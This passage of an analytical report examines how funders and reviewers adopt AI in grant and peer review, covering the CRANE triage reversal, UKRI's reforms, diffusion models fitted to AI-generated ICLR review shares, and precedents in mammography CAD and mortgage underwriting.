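The two human checkers overruled the system on 38% of its flags, so they were evidently not just approving its decisions. The figure may also reflect poorly on the AI, since two people thought more than a third of the proposals it flagged as weak deserved a full review. Briefly quotes a foundation representative as saying that the screen removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected", but the reinstatements suggest that the AI alone could not have guaranteed this.

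Ordinary accuracy can't show whether the foundation lost any good projects among the 76. Only 34 of 714 applicants won, so a program that rejected everybody would be right about 95% of the time. The useful measure is how many eventual winners the screen would have removed. Finding out requires sending the flagged proposals to reviewers anyway, without telling them about the flag.

Even this test would need data from several rounds before the foundation could say with much confidence that the screen removes almost no proposals that deserve funding. At the 2025 success rate, a random 76 proposals would contain about four winners, and the chance of their containing none is under 2%. So if none of the 76 screened-out proposals succeeded in a blind review, the screen would clearly be doing better than a lottery. But if 2% of screened-out proposals deserved funding, a batch of 76 would still contain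 no winners more than a fifth of the time.

The benefit is also modest. Reviewers were spared 76 of the 714 proposals (about 11%), but two people had to look through 122 proposals to achieve this. That is a decent saving if each proposal needs several specialists.

Few other funders have gone this far. The handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues came out of a project at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) with 13 funders, including the German Research Foundation, the Swedish Research Council and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Of the 13, only "la Caixa" is a clear case of a funder using AI to judge merit in a live competition. UKRI, another partner, has so far tested this only on past applications. One in 13 is about 8%, which probably overstates the share among all funders, because those that join a project on AI are likely to be more interested in it than others. The share would be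 smaller still if weighted by applications, since several of the partners are national funders that receive thousands a year.

### Rejection and reversal at CRANE

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, funds CRANE, a network of UK cybersecurity researchers that awards small grants of its own. On 15 June, CRANE (2026) offered up to about £580,000 in total for pilot projects of up to nine months. Each project could receive up to £50,000, so the full sum would cover at least eleven. One suggested topic was how to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

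CRANE told applicants in the call that it might use AI in the initial assessment of proposals, that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. In slides for an online talk the same month, it told applicants that it might use AI tools in evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

Applicants had to register by 13 July and submit by 31 July. The panel was to meet in the first or second week of September, and CRANE planned to announce results by 11 September. That left six weeks, mostly in August, for the whole review. The reviewers, like the applicants, were to come from CRANE's membership.

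On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them, and that academics were dismayed. By 5 October, the objections had led CRANE to agree to reassess all the applications, including the half that passed the AI triage, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed and does not mention the triage.

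CRANE's advance notice that it might use AI did not protect it. Applicants reading the call could reasonably have expected AI to help reviewers, since the next clause made reviewers accountable for their reviews. But proposals rejected in the triage had no reviewer. The promise about final rankings didn't cover them either, because they were eliminated before ranking. A notice that "AI may be used" could mean anything from spell-checking to rejecting proposals outright, and people appear to consent to whichever use they imagine.

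CRANE and "la Caixa" differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause of their different outcomes. Still, two differences stand out. People at "la Caixa" looked at each flagged proposal, and the foundation removed 11% of applicants, while CRANE removed half. Human review matters more when a screen removes more applicants. An AI screen is safest when it rejects only the very worst proposals. To remove half the field, it has to reject middling proposals, which are hard to tell apart and on which a funder's own reviewers disagree. At "la Caixa", two people wanted to reinstate 38% of the bottom sixth, and they would probably have wanted to reinstate a larger share of a bottom half.

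CRANE rejected half of its applicants at level 5. This would not settle the earlier question about level 5 at national funders, because CRANE distributes a national funder's money but is not a national funder itself. That is a gap in the question, since large funders delegate much of their small grant-making to networks, universities and charities, which have fewer staff and shorter timetables and may well try automatic rejection first. A forecast that covers only decisions made within NIH or UKRI would miss them.

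### What UKRI plans to do

UKRI has its own reasons to want faster assessment. It promises in its strategy to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, and applications are rising. RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* reports a 57% increase across 12 funders between ChatGPT's launch and late 2025. In September 2026 the science minister, Chris McDonald, presented the reforms and called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", which Salmon (2026) describes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* as quite emotive language.

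UKRI is introducing eight measures from October 2026, and only one gives AI a part in assessing applications. That measure is to explore "AI-assisted assessment". Two others reduce the number of applications, by limiting demand for popular calls and by making fewer, larger and longer awards for government priorities. Another two change who does the assessing. UKRI will make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals, and it will test a first triage by its own staff, who could reject weak applications. The remaining three are to interview applicants for higher-risk awards, give programme directors more freedom to choose an assessment method, and try scoring applications on several weighted criteria.

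For anyone forecasting AI use, the other seven measures matter at least as much as AI, the eighth, because they can reduce the need for it. A funder that has cut its applications by a third with institutional quotas has less need for AI to read them. Salmon notes that quotas move the sorting to universities, where an earlier UKRI-commissioned review saw a risk of extra bias and poorer selection. Staff triage, however, could encourage AI use. Once a funder lets its staff reject some applications themselves, an AI score would be useful at that step, and the staff are already there to check it. UKRI is working on desk rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland.

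British funders have tested machine grading of research before. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels periodically grade the research of UK universities, and public funding depends on the grades. In 2022 Mike Thelwall and colleagues at the University of Wolverhampton studied whether machine learning could predict the grades of journal articles submitted to the 2021 exercise. They trained models on reviewers' scores for half the articles in a field, using inputs that included citation data and words from titles and abstracts, and tested them on the other half. In the field where the models did best, they matched the reviewers' grades on 72% of articles. In the arts and humanities they did little or no better than giving every article the most common grade.

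The models were attractive because they could make the exercise cheaper and less bureaucratic, according to RoRI's *Machine learning, metrics & merit*, which announces a workshop on the subject with Research England, the body within UKRI that funds English universities. But 72% agreement still leaves more than a quarter of articles with the wrong grade. Such errors partly cancel out in a department that submits hundreds of articles, but may not in one that submits twenty. A model that relies on citations also gives universities a reason to chase them. The REF did not replace its reviewers with the models.

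LLMs have reopened the question because they can work from the full text and need no citations. UKRI opened data from up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test generative AI in review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. One project it funded is a 12-month, £106,078 study described in the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review*. The team is testing AI in four roles on past applications, both funded and unfunded: screening out low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, merging the human reviews into one, and scoring single criteria such as originality. In a separate study, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had LLMs score 2,267 UK applications and sees a possible use for them in the first stage of review but not at the final panel.

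The eighth measure begins the same way, with a trial on past applications. UKRI will work with the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how to fund research, to compare AI's conclusions about those applications with the decisions people made. Such a trial cannot harm applicants. UKRI has given no date for using AI on live applications, and says it will keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

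A retrospective trial has two weaknesses that UKRI would need to address before drawing conclusions from it. First, UKRI publishes the titles and summaries of the projects it funds, and those projects go on to produce papers. An LLM trained on this material might recognise funded proposals without assessing them, which would make its results look better than they should. Using only applications more recent than the model's training data would avoid this. Second, many past applicants wrote their proposals without AI. If clumsy writing used to go with weak science, a model could do well on old applications by relying on writing quality, then do much worse on new ones because any applicant can now use a chatbot to tidy the prose. A trial on new applications, with the AI's scores hidden until the panel has decided, would address both weaknesses.

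## How can early uptake be turned into a forecast?

Forecasting uptake in 2030 from today's figures requires a rule for how uptake changes over time. Reviewers decide individually whether to use a chatbot, and many copy their colleagues, so the number of users tends to follow an S-shaped curve that economists have studied since the 1950s. Journals and funders decide rarely and by committee, and can reverse a decision in one meeting, so forecasting their uptake requires a different model and more outside evidence.

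### The S-shaped curve

American farmers began to buy hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed, in the 1930s. Iowa switched within a few years, while parts of the South took much longer. To compare such places, the economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same curve, the logistic, to the figures for each state and crop district:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here F(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling where the share levels off, the slope b sets how fast it climbs, and a sets the starting date. Griliches traced the starting dates to when seed companies found an area worth entering, and the slopes and ceilings largely to how much farmers gained by switching. Griliches (1960) reported similar curves for combines, corn pickers and doctors' use of new drugs.

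The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of users to remaining non-users. If 10 of 100 eventual adopters have adopted so far, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year. If that factor is three, they rise to 0.33, 1, 3 and 9 over the next four years, which means 25, 50, 75 and then 90 users. The number of users grows slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

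The sociologist Everett Rogers explained this shape in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Most people judge a new tool by the experience of people they know, so adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from. It slows again at the end, when there are few non-users left to persuade.

But a logistic curve doesn't include the causes of adoption. Looking back on his corn work, Griliches noted that time in the curve is "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises simply because the years pass. Real adoption is often less smooth. The economic historian Richard Sutch has argued that the drought of 1936 led many farmers to adopt hybrid corn because it survived better. In peer review, Shen and Wang found that AI use rose gradually at *Nature Communications*, with the largest increase between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. They suggest that the release of a better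 free version of ChatGPT in May 2024 may be part of the reason.

### Two reasons to adopt

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that separates outside influence from imitation. In any year, the chance that a remaining non-user adopts is p + qF, where F is the share of eventual users who have already done so. The number p stands for influences such as advertising and news, which work even when nobody else has adopted. The number q stands for the pull of existing users. Together they give this curve:

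F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At these values, about 3% of non-users adopt per year at the start. The rate rises to 22%, mostly from imitation, once half the eventual users have adopted. Adoption reaches 33% of the ceiling after five years and 81% after ten.

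LLM use among reviewers has climbed faster than the average Bass curve. Reviewers wrote their ICLR 2024 and 2025 reviews about one and two years after ChatGPT appeared, when the average curve would have reached 4% and 9% of its ceiling. Shen and Wang's classifier flagged 7.32% and 19.99% of all reviews. The gap is unsurprising, since reviewers can try a chatbot in an evening without buying anything.

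### Fitting a curve to the ICLR reviews

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 had only those two shares and wanted to predict 2026 and 2027. The logistic curve has three unknowns, so the forecaster must assume one, and the natural choice is the ceiling.

With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews rose from 0.079 in 2024 to 0.250 in 2025, a factor of about 3.2. Multiplying by the same factor each year gives a ratio of 0.79 in 2026, or 44% of reviews, and 2.5 in 2027, or 71%.

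If the ceiling is 40%, the 2025 share is already half the maximum. The ratio of the share to the remaining distance below the ceiling rises from 0.22 to 1.0, a factor of about 4.5. Applying that factor each year gives a forecast of 33% for 2026 and 38% for 2027.

Both curves pass exactly through the two points, as would a curve with any other ceiling above 20%, so we cannot tell from the data which ceiling is right. By 2027 the two forecasts are 33 percentage points apart, entirely because they assume different ceilings.

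The first later figure comes from Pangram, which classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. That is the top of its five categories, which start at fully human-written and include three grades of AI editing (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). Over half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, and both forecasts, 33% and 44%, fall between 21% and that share. Shen and Wang describe the reviews their classifier flags as having strong AI characteristics and little human editing, which is close to Pangram's top category. If the two categories match, both curves were far too high and the ceiling is not much above 20%. Pangram's top label seems fairly reliable. Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated, and Pangram had independently put 50 of them in its top category.

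A better test applies the same detector to every year. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews up to the 2027 edition, whose reviews became public in November 2026. Gusev set each detector's threshold so that only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 exceeded it.

| ICLR edition | Reviews written | Curve with ceiling 100% | Curve with ceiling 40% | Pangram, fully AI | MELD | GigaCheck |
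|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | autumn 2023 | 7.3% | 7.3% | – | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | autumn 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | – | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | autumn 2025 | 44% | 33% | 21% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | autumn 2026 | 71% | 38% | – | 62.7% | 16.8% |

The detectors' estimates are nearly the same for two editions and then diverge. By MELD's count, the forecast with a 100% ceiling was almost exactly right for 2026 and somewhat high for 2027. By GigaCheck's count, uptake stopped growing in 2025, and even the forecast with a 40% ceiling was too high.

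MELD and GigaCheck most likely show different trends because they measure different things. When Gusev had an LLM polish 2,100 human reviews without changing their points, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck 7.7%. So the share of reviews written outright by an LLM may have levelled off at around a sixth or a fifth, while the share written or edited with one kept rising. GigaCheck missed about a third of fully generated reviews in a test with five LLMs, but it caught 99 out of 100 from each of two newer models, so its flat trend is probably not caused by a failure to detect new models. The trend also isn't flat everywhere, since the share GigaCheck flagged among accepted ICML papers rose from 16.6% in 2025 to 30.2% in 2026.

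The share of criticisms that draw on a paper's appendix offers evidence that does not depend on writing style. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found that current LLMs draw about 62% of their criticisms at least partly from the appendix, whereas human reviewers of ICLR 2021 to 2024 drew 8.4%. In the reviews posted for ICLR 2027 the figure was 27.6%. If those reviews were a simple mixture of the two kinds of criticism, about 36% of the criticisms would have come from an LLM, since 27.6 lies 36% of the way from 8.4 to 62. This estimate is rough because it comes from 200 reviews and human habits may have changed too. But it falls between the two detectors' estimates, as one would expect if many reviewers take some of their points from an LLM and supply the rest themselves.

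A forecaster has to decide which quantity to forecast before fitting a model. "Reviews containing some LLM text" and "reviews written by an LLM" have different ceilings, and may have had them since 2023.

Three data points are enough to calculate the ceiling instead of assuming it, but until growth has clearly slowed, small changes in the figures change the result greatly. MELD's figures for 2024 to 2026 give an impossible ceiling of 142% and a forecast of 84% for 2027, when MELD's actual figure was 63%. Its figures for 2025 to 2027 give a ceiling of 69%.

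Surveys of reviewers are a safer starting point for estimating the ceiling on uptake. They can pick up uses that leave no mark on the text, such as asking an LLM to check a proof and then writing the report unaided. A ban does not bring the ceiling down to zero, since 22.5% of the reviewers Kim and colleagues surveyed under ICML's ban said they had used an LLM.

Uptake trends can also break because of outside changes, such as a jump in the number of papers to review. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), the number of papers under review at ICLR grew by 43%, 44%, 64% and 65% in the four editions to 2026. It then grew by 115% in 2027, so a forecast based on the previous year's growth rate would have been too low. Reviewers at ICML often blamed their workload for questionable LLM use, so a jump like this could also increase LLM uptake.

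### Why institutions need another model

An S-shaped curve works for adoption by thousands of people making small private choices. But there are only a few large AI conferences and a few dozen national funders, and each either authorises a use of AI or does not, so a smooth curve through their decisions has little meaning. A forecaster can instead estimate the chance that a conference or funder will authorise a particular use.

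Let h be the chance that a body which has not yet authorised a use does so in a given year. The chance that it still has not done so after t years is (1 − h)^t, so the expected share of bodies that have is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If h = 10% of the remaining non-adopters adopt each year, total adoption reaches 10% after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Adoption grows fastest at the start and doesn't follow an S-curve, because the model assumes that people don't imitate earlier adopters. This is the Bass model in yearly steps, with the imitation coefficient q set to zero.

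Leaving out imitation is a simplification, because funders talk to one another and a successful trial at one would raise h at the rest. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (Rossman, 2009) gives a reason why this simplification may sometimes be reasonable. People judge an innovation partly by whether it fits rules and categories they already accept. A funder that has long used software to match reviewers to proposals can install a better matcher without waiting to see what others do. But an AI score for scientific merit fits no accepted category, so a funder considering one will probably want to see others use one first. h should therefore differ by level of use, and imitation matters more at levels 4 and 5 than at level 1.

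We can estimate h by dividing the number of authorisations by the number of years in which each body could have acted, summed across all bodies. Among the 13 funders in the RoRI project, "la Caixa" is the one clear case of AI judging merit in a live competition. If, for illustration, all 13 have had three years in which to start, there has been one start in 39 funder-years, so h is about 2.6% a year. The chance that a given funder starts within five years is then about 12%.

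A single event is very weak evidence, though. One start in 39 would not be surprising if the true yearly chance were anywhere between about 0.1% and 13%, which means a five-year chance of anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. The forecast also depends on how the question is worded. At 2.6% a year, one named funder has a 10% chance of starting within four years, but the chance that at least one of three named funders starts in that time is 27%, if they decide independently.

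### Reversals

The formula so far treats authorisation as permanent. CRANE took about a month to go from rejecting applicants by AI triage to promising to reassess them all. Let r be the chance that a body which has authorised a use withdraws it in a given year, and suppose that it may later authorise it again with the usual chance h. The expected share with the use in force is then

h/(h + r) × (1 − (1 − h − r)^t)

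With h = 10%, reversals change the result as follows.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 37% | 54% | 67% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 32% | 33% |

Reversals have so little effect in the first year or two that a forecaster would see about the same growth in all three rows. After ten years, a 20% chance of withdrawal has halved the share. If a scandal made a body unwilling to try again, the share would be even lower.

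Whether a forecast needs to account for reversals depends on the question. "Will NIH use AI merit scores in an open call by the end of 2030?" resolves as "yes" even if NIH drops the scores a year later, so the simple formula applies. A question about how many funders use such scores on 31 December 2030 needs the formula with reversals. Reversals can also be toward allowing AI, as when ICML relaxed its ban for 2026. Neither formula covers unofficial use, which continues under a ban.

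### Reference classes

The handful of recent cases are too few to estimate h or a ceiling, so the rest of the evidence has to come from older ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked out the basic method for forecasting from past cases with Amos Tversky in the 1970s, and one of his own projects shows why it is needed. He was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, and the members guessed they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years, and the book went unused.

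Kahneman calls the team's guess the "inside view", because they built it from the details of their own plan. The "outside view" starts from the record of similar cases, the reference class, then adjusts for what is special about the current case. The expert knew that record but had not thought to use it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure for transport planners. They choose a class of past projects, list how far each overran its budget, and decide how much risk of an overrun they will accept. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, the base estimate was £255 million. Based on past rail projects, limiting the chance of an overrun to one in five meant adding 57%, which brought the budget to £400 million.

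Choosing the reference class is the hard part. AI screening of grant applications is a new use of a chatbot, a decision aid for experts, a change to peer review and a cost-cutting measure at a public body. Each description suggests a different set of past cases, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each find one that supports their view.

A good reference class should match the case being forecast on who makes the decision and who is blamed for mistakes, since these differ most between a reviewer's private use of a chatbot and a funder's official AI screening. It should have enough cases to give a meaningful percentage, and those cases should be chosen because they were launched, regardless of their results.

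When two classes both seem relevant, it is better to combine them than to choose one. In an invented example, 14 of 20 aids (70%) that professionals could adopt privately became routine within ten years, compared with 5 of 25 (20%) that took over part of a public body's formal decision. AI screening at a funder is more like the public-body cases, and giving them three times the weight yields a forecast of about 33%. The weights are a judgement, but readers can see and change them. Even if a class contains no successes, a forecast of zero is too low. Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count, turns zero successes in eight cases into a forecast of 10%.

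Averages from past cases can also steady a curve fitted to new data, as Sultan and colleagues propose. In the ICLR example with a 100% ceiling, the two points imply a slope of 1.15 a year, compared with an average p + q of 0.41 in the older cases. Using the midpoint, 0.78, lowers the 2026 forecast from 44% to 35%. That moves it closer to Pangram's 21% and further from MELD's 45%. Because those two figures differ so much, forecasters who use past cases still need to define what they are counting.

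### The cases that left no record

Most published adoption curves describe innovations that succeeded, because researchers rarely fit curves to products that sold poorly. Economists remember hybrid corn because nearly every farmer in the Corn Belt came to plant it. A reference class drawn from these curves suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Rogers criticised diffusion research for a similar "pro-innovation bias", and opened his book with a failed two-year campaign in a Peruvian village, which persuaded 11 of 200 families to boil their drinking water.

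Suppose 100 decision aids come onto the market, 30 take off and follow the average Bass curve to a ceiling of 100%, and the other 70 disappear. After ten years, the survivors have reached 81% of their possible users. A forecaster who looks only at aids still in use will expect 81% for the next one, but the average over all 100 is 24%. The Bass curve predicts how fast a tool spreads if it takes off, so the forecaster still has to multiply that prediction by the chance that it takes off.

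This correction is small for reviewers' own use of LLMs, which has already taken off. It matters much more for AI screening and AI decisions, which very few bodies have started using. Failures there are easy to miss. CRANE's funding page doesn't mention its AI triage, so someone compiling cases from funders' websites in 2030 would overlook it. A sound list has to start from announcements, calls and pilot reports made at the time, and follow each project to its end, including those that stopped being mentioned.

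## Which expert decision aids spread quickly, and did they improve decisions?

Three decision aids went from rare to routine in the United States: software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, credit scoring for mortgages, and programs that grade essays. Clinics took up the mammography software after Medicare began paying extra for it. Mortgage lenders began using credit scoring when the two companies that bought their loans pressed them to, and examiners turned to machine grading because they had so many essays to grade. Clinics, lenders and examiners all adopted these aids without waiting for proof that decisions would improve. Because all three aids caught on, we can't use them to estimate how often decision aids succeed.

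### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

Radiologists find about four or five cancers in every 1,000 women they screen. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks areas of the X-ray image that might be cancer. The radiologist normally reads the image first, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back. CAD corresponds to level 3 of the five-level scale because the clinic shows the software's marks to a human, who makes the decision.

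The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. Three years later, radiologists were using CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains why use then grew. Screening was becoming more popular, but reading mammograms paid badly and too few radiologists were trained to do it. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, responded by paying more for mammograms read with CAD. The extra fee was later about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20.

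Medicare's billing records show what followed. The 2004 and 2008 figures come from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), and the 2007 figure comes from Ridley's *Survey finds widespread acceptance of mammography CAD*. The last column is the average Bass curve described earlier, starting in 1998 and levelling off at 92%.

| Year | Screening mammograms read with CAD | Average Bass curve |
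|---|---|---|
| 2001 | under 5% (all US) | 14% |
| 2004 | 39% (Medicare) | 40% |
| 2007 | 67% (Medicare) | 68% |
| 2008 | 74% (Medicare) | 75% |

The curve matches the data closely from 2004 onwards, but some of that must be luck, because no forecaster could have known its 92% ceiling in advance. That figure is the share of digital mammography facilities that had CAD in 2016. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve gives 81% for 2008. The miss in 2001 is more instructive, because a forecaster looking at that year's figures would have concluded that CAD was failing, and could have foreseen the jump only by knowing that Medicare was about to pay for it.

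*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* gives an increase in CAD use from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, which overstates the rise. The underlying count covers only digital mammograms read with CAD, and many clinics still used film in 2003, so part of the increase comes from the switch to digital images.

In 2008, private offices used CAD on 81% of screening mammograms, and hospitals used it on 70%. This fits the idea that the fee mattered, but the gap is too small to prove it.

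### What the accuracy studies found

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network, links mammogram records to cancer registries, so its researchers can check which women turned out to have cancer. In 2007 they published results from 43 facilities in three states, covering 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities installed computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time.

After seven mammography facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), specificity, the share of women without breast cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. Sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the increase. The researchers estimated that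 CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

The rarity of breast cancer explains much of this. The software put up to four marks on an average mammogram, so for every mark that pointed to a real cancer, radiologists had to check and dismiss nearly 2,000 that did not. Even a careful radiologist will act on some of these false marks.

A much larger study in 2015, which used digital mammograms instead of the older film images, found no benefit from CAD. It covered 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD, when they were still learning to use it, did not change the results.

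Among the 107 radiologists who had read images both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The researchers advised caution about this subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD for harder images. But CAD could plausibly lower sensitivity, because an earlier reader study found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Grant reviewers who read notes written by ARPA-H's LLM could likewise overlook problems that the notes leave out.

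Clinics kept using CAD after the consortium's results. John Keen, a Chicago radiologist, and colleagues had expected use to fall, but they found that 91.4% of digital facilities had CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, Radiology Business reports. They suggested that radiologists might not know of the evidence or accept it. Many radiologists also believed that CAD helped them spot microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can signal ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer. The 2015 study found more of these cases with CAD, 1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9 without it, but doctors disagree about how much women gain from finding them.

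By then CAD was costing the US health system more than $400 million a year. In an analysis described by The ASCO Post, researchers linked about $279 million of Medicare's spending to CAD. The extra fees made up about $163 million of that, and most of the rest went on follow-up tests and treatment. In January 2017, new mammography codes that included CAD replaced the separate billing codes, according to EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer. This ended both the separate charge and the billing record from which researchers had counted CAD's use.

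For well over a decade, CAD's popularity was a misleading guide to whether it worked. Likewise, the share of reviewers who use an LLM may not show whether LLMs improve reviews.

### Evidence before wide use in Sweden

European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram independently. Because each mammogram there already got a second opinion, the promise of detection software was to save a radiologist's time. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on whether one radiologist with computer-aided detection (CAD) was at least as accurate as two without it, in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*.

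A Swedish team then tested a newer generation of AI in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for nearly 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual two readings. For the other half, AI marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

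The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The team had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, so the upper end of the range had to be below 1.20, a condition it narrowly met. The data are compatible with AI preventing about a third of interval cancers or causing up to 18% more of them.

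The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Breast cancer screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial does not isolate the effect of better software, because the AI was both newer than the software in the American studies and used for a different task. CAD added marks to every image and left the workload unchanged or increased it, whereas the Swedish system determined how much human attention each image received. That is close to triage at a funder, with the large difference that a radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram.

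Lund University says that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. The trial published several results before its final ones in January 2026, so these regions could act on good evidence about safety and workload. American clinics have waited less for evidence. In a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% said they had already adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. Respondents may be keener on AI than their colleagues, but the figure suggests that only some health systems test AI before adopting it.

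England has also chosen to test AI-aided breast cancer screening before adopting it. In November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Full results are unlikely before the end of 2029. An institution that requires a trial like this delays adoption by several years.

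### Credit scores and automated mortgage underwriting

A mortgage underwriter judges whether a borrower is likely to repay. Until the mid-1990s, underwriters usually read a file on the applicant's income, debts, savings and past payments and compared it with written guidelines. A credit score condenses the payment record into one number. Automated underwriting combines that number with facts about the loan, such as the down payment, to estimate the chance of default.

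Lenders had long known about credit scoring. Fair Isaac sold its first scoring system in 1958, and credit card issuers relied on scores well before mortgage lenders did.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in effect made the decision to adopt underwriting software and credit scores for the whole mortgage industry. The two companies, both chartered by Congress, buy mortgages from lenders, who use the money to lend again. A lender that ignores their standards has to keep the loan or find another buyer. In 1995 Fannie Mae released an underwriting program called Desktop Underwriter, Freddie Mac released one called Loan Prospector, and both urged lenders to use credit scores. In a letter that July, Freddie Mac recommended only a basic review for borrowers who scored above 660 and particular caution for those below 620.

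Lenders had their own reasons to adopt the programs, which gave an answer in minutes, while a manual decision could take days. When interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, as they did in 1998, a lender with a program could handle the surge without hiring and training more underwriters.

*A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (2000), by the Freddie Mac economist John Straka, describes the change, which took about five years. By the early 2000s, automated underwriting programs assessed most of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Exact figures for each year are harder to find than they are for CAD, partly because federal disclosure rules did not make lenders report their use of these programs until 2018. Nearly four decades passed between the first scoring system and the 1995 letters, but routine use followed within a few years, so extending the earlier trend would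 have given a very poor forecast.

The evidence on accuracy is much better for automated underwriting than for CAD. In *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn (2002) studied roughly a thousand loans that Freddie Mac had bought before Loan Prospector existed. Freddie Mac's underwriters had reviewed the files again and judged about half of the loans acceptable. Loan Prospector accepted more than four-fifths, and those loans defaulted less often than the ones the underwriters had accepted. Approval rates rose most for underserved groups, including minority borrowers.

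Gates, Perry and Zorn all worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result. Their sample included only loans that lenders had approved, so it provides no direct evidence about rejected applicants. This problem is worse for a funder that screens out proposals. A bank can at least check its approvals by seeing which loans default within a few years, but a funder has no equally clear measure even for the projects it funds.

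Loan Prospector automated approvals. Loans it accepted went through with little further judgement, while doubtful ones went to a human underwriter. The "la Caixa" Foundation and CRANE instead automated rejections. A lender profits from every good loan and can make more of them, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to turn most applicants down. Automated underwriting mostly helped people get approved, so it met less resistance from applicants than an AI screen for grants is likely to meet.

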